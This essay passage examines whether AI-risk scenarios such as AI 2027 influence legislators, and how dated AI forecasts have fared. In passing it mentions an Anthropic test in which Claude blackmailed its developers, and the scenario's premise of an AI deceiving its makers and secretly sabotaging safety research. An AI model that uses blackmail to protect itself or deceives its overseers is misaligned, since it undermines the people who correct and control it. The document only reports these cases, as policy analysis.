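In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor then dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias but kept one that the public could inspect it, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote after a dispute over racial discrimination in which no academics testified. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition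 won some Republican votes, and all six academics who gave evidence supported it. The academics may have helped, but the two bills differed in other ways, including which businesses opposed them.

By this account, new laws keep bipartisan support while they are vague and mild, and lose it when they become specific. The Illinois audit requirement doesn't fit that very well, because it imposes a firm duty on private companies yet passed the House 110–0. One possible explanation is that catastrophic risk isn't yet a partisan issue like racial discrimination or the size of government. Another is that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, since Republicans in the survey gave companies' views much more weight than Democrats did. Both explanations are guesses, but they suggest that who supports a bill may matter at least as much as the scenario a briefer presents for 2030.

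### Who has read *AI 2027*

The best-known political reader of *AI 2027* is JD Vance, a former senator who was vice president when he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The committee in *AI 2027* faces the same problem. But American politicians had worried about Chinese AI for years before the story appeared, and Vance did not say that it had changed his mind.

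Members of Congress were using similar language a month later. At a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Jill Tokuda asked whether a state could lose control of a superintelligence that would then act independently, and Nathaniel Moran asked about AI automating AI research. Both ideas are central to *AI 2027*, which came out less than three months before the hearing, but the remarks quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* don't mention it. Tokuda was responding to testimony by Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, and Neal Dunn cited an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had blackmailed its developers.

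Dusty Johnson said at the hearing that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many" of them. Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and comply with the laws that apply to people. But this fear had not yet changed what Congress as a whole was doing. That same week, it still seemed likely to restrict state AI regulation for ten years.

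By April 2026 members had a more recent reason to worry. Anthropic had announced that it was limiting access to its Mythos model because it appeared able to break into the computer systems of banks, governments and large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April at which many members worried openly about this. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but he still wanted the government to fund safety research. Beall was on this panel too, so members' concern may have come partly from the same witness and partly from the new model.

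In May, 35 members of Congress signed a joint letter after the Mythos announcement. Hinton's Senate briefing in September followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Events and documents

This record suggests that members speak more readily in response to events than to scenarios. Events are easier to cite because a member who mentions Mythos only has to repeat what a company has announced about its own product, while citing *AI 2027* means defending a prediction.

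Events and scenarios are hard to separate, however. Congress learned of Mythos through a company's description of what its model could do, and the blackmail came from a test that Anthropic had set up. A legislator who had read a story about an AI deceiving its makers might take that test more seriously than one who hadn't. The story would then have affected how she understood the test, though she would mention only the test. This influence would also be invisible if the story had been read by a witness or by the aide who wrote her questions.

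The order of events doesn't establish whether *AI 2027* influenced politicians, because new models, the Claude experiment and a great deal of lobbying also came before the June hearing. Vance also chose to read it, perhaps because he was already worried. To attribute a letter or a bill to a document, a researcher would have to know what the same politicians would have done without it.

A randomised trial could test whether scenarios change what legislators believe and do, but it would be difficult to run in Congress. Suppose 10% of members would normally cosponsor an AI bill, and reading a scenario raised that to 16%, the same relative gain as in the veterans' briefings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 490 members in each group, and the House has only 435 in total. State legislatures together have enough members. A caucus could also randomise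 across bills, as Zelizer did. It could brief members on some AI bills with a scenario and on others with a plain technical summary, then compare which bills they cosponsored and how they voted.

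## How dated scenarios have held up, and what misses cost

A legislator who cosponsors a bill because of a scenario set in 2027 may have to defend her decision in 2028, when everyone can see what happened. Naming a year lets people check the scenario, which can make its writer more credible, but it also gives the bill's opponents an easy argument if the predicted events don't happen that year.

Kokotajlo had gained from taking this risk once before. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right and lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on *AI 2027*, but readers could check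 Kokotajlo's dates, which had been public for years.

### The authors' own grades

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the group's scenario.

The group calculates pace by comparing progress in the world with progress in the story. In the story, leading AI companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so it moved at roughly a third of the story's pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

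The group's formula assumes that AI automates coding at the start of 2027 in the story, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, that would take 28 months, until about August 2027, and at 65% it would take 32 months, until about December. Both dates assume a constant pace, but the group expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. After allowing for that, it moved the start of the story's final rush to superintelligence from late 2027 to mid-2028.

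The AI Futures Project gave a preliminary figure of 75% in July 2026 and a range of 70–90% in August. The increase came partly from faster progress and partly from a change in which predictions were graded. For the August grading, the group dropped its mid-2025 test predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss. It also dropped its late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, so not all of the changes helped its score.

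The authors chose the measures, estimated some of the results and graded their own predictions. They publish the spreadsheet, though, and did not always choose the method that gave the highest score. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 would have given 75%, but they thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged by category and reported the lower figure.

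Such grades are easy to misread. One author explained to an outside reviewer at Second Thoughts that a score of 17% for AI's contribution to research described the pace of change, not the size of the contribution. The score was low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was contributing when the scenario began.

A single percentage also leaves out much of the plot. In the story, China has brought its AI companies into one project by mid-2026, but the authors concede that this probably hasn't happened. The story's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the authors put the real lead at zero to two months. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Revenue could match the story exactly without making it any more likely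 that an AI system will secretly sabotage safety research.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI an even chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

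| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later, partly because the group had corrected its timeline model. In April 2026, both men moved their dates earlier after time horizons kept growing quickly in newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

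A legislator who heard only one of these estimates could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In early 2026 the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A legislator who postponed a hearing because of it would have missed the reversal about three months later. The AI Futures Project complained that the article compared the project's 2025 estimate of the most likely year with a date calculated by its new model, which is a different kind of figure.

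The forecast dates moved again in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's effect on the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%.

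Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

Other evidence from the same month points the other way. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. It found that the length of real tasks AI could finish at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

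Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. If governments slow it down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong. A briefer who quotes the date should also state this assumption.

### Forecasts that were too low

Many forecasters have expected too little progress from AI. Lifland admitted in 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests of AI models. The experts asked about FrontierMath also forecast too low. By May 2026, AI had almost reached the time horizon that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected at the end of the year.

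A small error in a growth rate can compound into a large one. Ajeya Cotra's earlier model of when powerful AI would arrive assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the group's grades, later put the real figure at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about 3.7 times better at the first rate and 243 times better at the second. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a paper about a fairly easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

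Some forecasts have failed within weeks. A mid-January 2026 prediction of that year's time horizons already seemed clearly too low by early March (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

But forecasters sometimes expect too much. In a survey about AI in 2025, they predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI doubts that overestimating the test scores should lead forecasters as a whole to change their views much. Because forecasters err in both directions, a legislator can't correct an expert forecast just by moving every date earlier.

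### The slow scenarios in late 2026

The OECD paper's slowest scenario was already behind METR's measurements the month the paper came out. The British equivalent, GO-Science's Slow Burn, has lasted better, partly because it is newer and has progress slowing only after 2028. In that scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms experts at work whose results are easy to check, such as programming, but remains limited at producing new insights.

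The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that, by late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the Slow Burn scenario, in which AI produces few new insights four years later. Still, a supporter of Slow Burn could say that the scenario allows for it, because software can check a mathematical proof and a person took part in this one. Naam's data also suggest that AI remains much less capable at ordinary, messier work.

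GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025, and released a revised second edition in June 2026. The second edition cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

It replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint" even if the most advanced abilities took longer to arrive. It merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into the scenario that became Take-Off, since the two overlapped, and lowered that scenario's safety score from 4 to 1. The merger made room for Augmented Growth, which gives a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It also raised the adoption score from 3 to 5 in the scenario about job losses, on the grounds that AI could displace so many workers only if a great many firms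 used it.

The first edition gave AI Wild West, a scenario in which powerful models are widely available, a capability score of 3. The second edition renamed it Open Frontier and lowered the score to 1, which made it a slowdown scenario. Two of the five scenarios now describe a slowdown, up from one. Anyone who estimated the chance of a slowdown by counting scenarios would have doubled their estimate from 20% to 40% when the evidence pointed to faster progress.

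GO-Science lists these changes in an annex, which most scenario writers don't do. The list isn't completely reliable, since it scores Slow Burn 2 for access to AI, while the scenario itself gives 3.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

The best numbers on the harm from false alarms come from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Roughly three-quarters of US tornado warnings were false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This fits the idea that false alarms make people stop responding to warnings, although those places may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

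Other research suggests that people are more forgiving. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in one summer prompted evacuation orders but struck further north. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether households left the second time. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads. The students followed advice less often when it produced many false alarms, but reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more.

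None of these people were legislators, and AI warnings differ from weather warnings. Residents receive many tornado warnings from one agency and can learn how often it is wrong, but superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once. Legislators may instead judge AI warnings as a group, so one person's miss could damage someone else's credibility. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. A senator who remembers that claim may trust Kokotajlo less, even though Kokotajlo said something different.

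Unlike a tornado warning, which expires within about an hour, an AI prediction may come true after its deadline. One AI researcher gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, but if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds, a different company's model helped to solve one of the seven about a year later. The State of AI Report, which grades its own forecasts after twelve months, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked the prediction as a miss a year later, and the prediction then came true. The report still defends its strict deadline, on the grounds that a forecast needs a date by which it can be judged wrong.

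A precaution can be justified even if the danger never arrives. The $1 billion programme for a sudden acceleration in AI is worth its cost if the chance of one is above 10%. If the true chance is 20%, the state is right to pay for the programme, even though there is an 80% chance that no acceleration will happen. A legislator who explains this before the vote will find it easier to defend the programme afterwards than one who promised that the danger was coming.

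### Limiting the damage

Scenario writers can protect their credibility by giving a range before they give a year. "An even chance by 2029, and a one-in-five chance that it takes until after 2040" is harder to put in a headline than "2027", but it remains credible if 2027 passes without the predicted event. Writers should also keep earlier estimates next to the latest one, with the reasons for each change, as the AI Futures Project now does. A legislator can then see that Kokotajlo's date moved about three years later over 2025 and considerably earlier again in 2026. Those changes show his uncertainty better than any single date could.

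Writers should also say in advance what would count as a miss. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction, but put the chance of it coming true at only about 6%. It also asked for a more precise definition and for predictions about the period before 2027, so that people could notice a miss early. Sceptics should be just as specific. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that nothing "particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027, but two senators could disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in already counts.

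The AI Futures Project has named several figures to watch at the end of 2026. If events keep pace with its scenario, the leading company will have annual revenue of $55 billion, and AI will complete coding tasks of about three working weeks (120 hours) with 80% success. The revenue figure can be checked against the company's accounts, but METR trusts its current tasks only for measurements up to 16 hours, so the group may not be able to tell whether it was right about coding. It also expects to remain unsure, even with these figures, whether the final acceleration will begin in 2027.

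Legislators can prepare for that uncertainty in the bill itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against any plan that needs more time than that. He is equally critical of plans that depend on the crucial events happening in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer. An audit law could address both concerns by taking effect before the end of 2027 and requiring a review in 2029, whether or not anything dramatic has happened.
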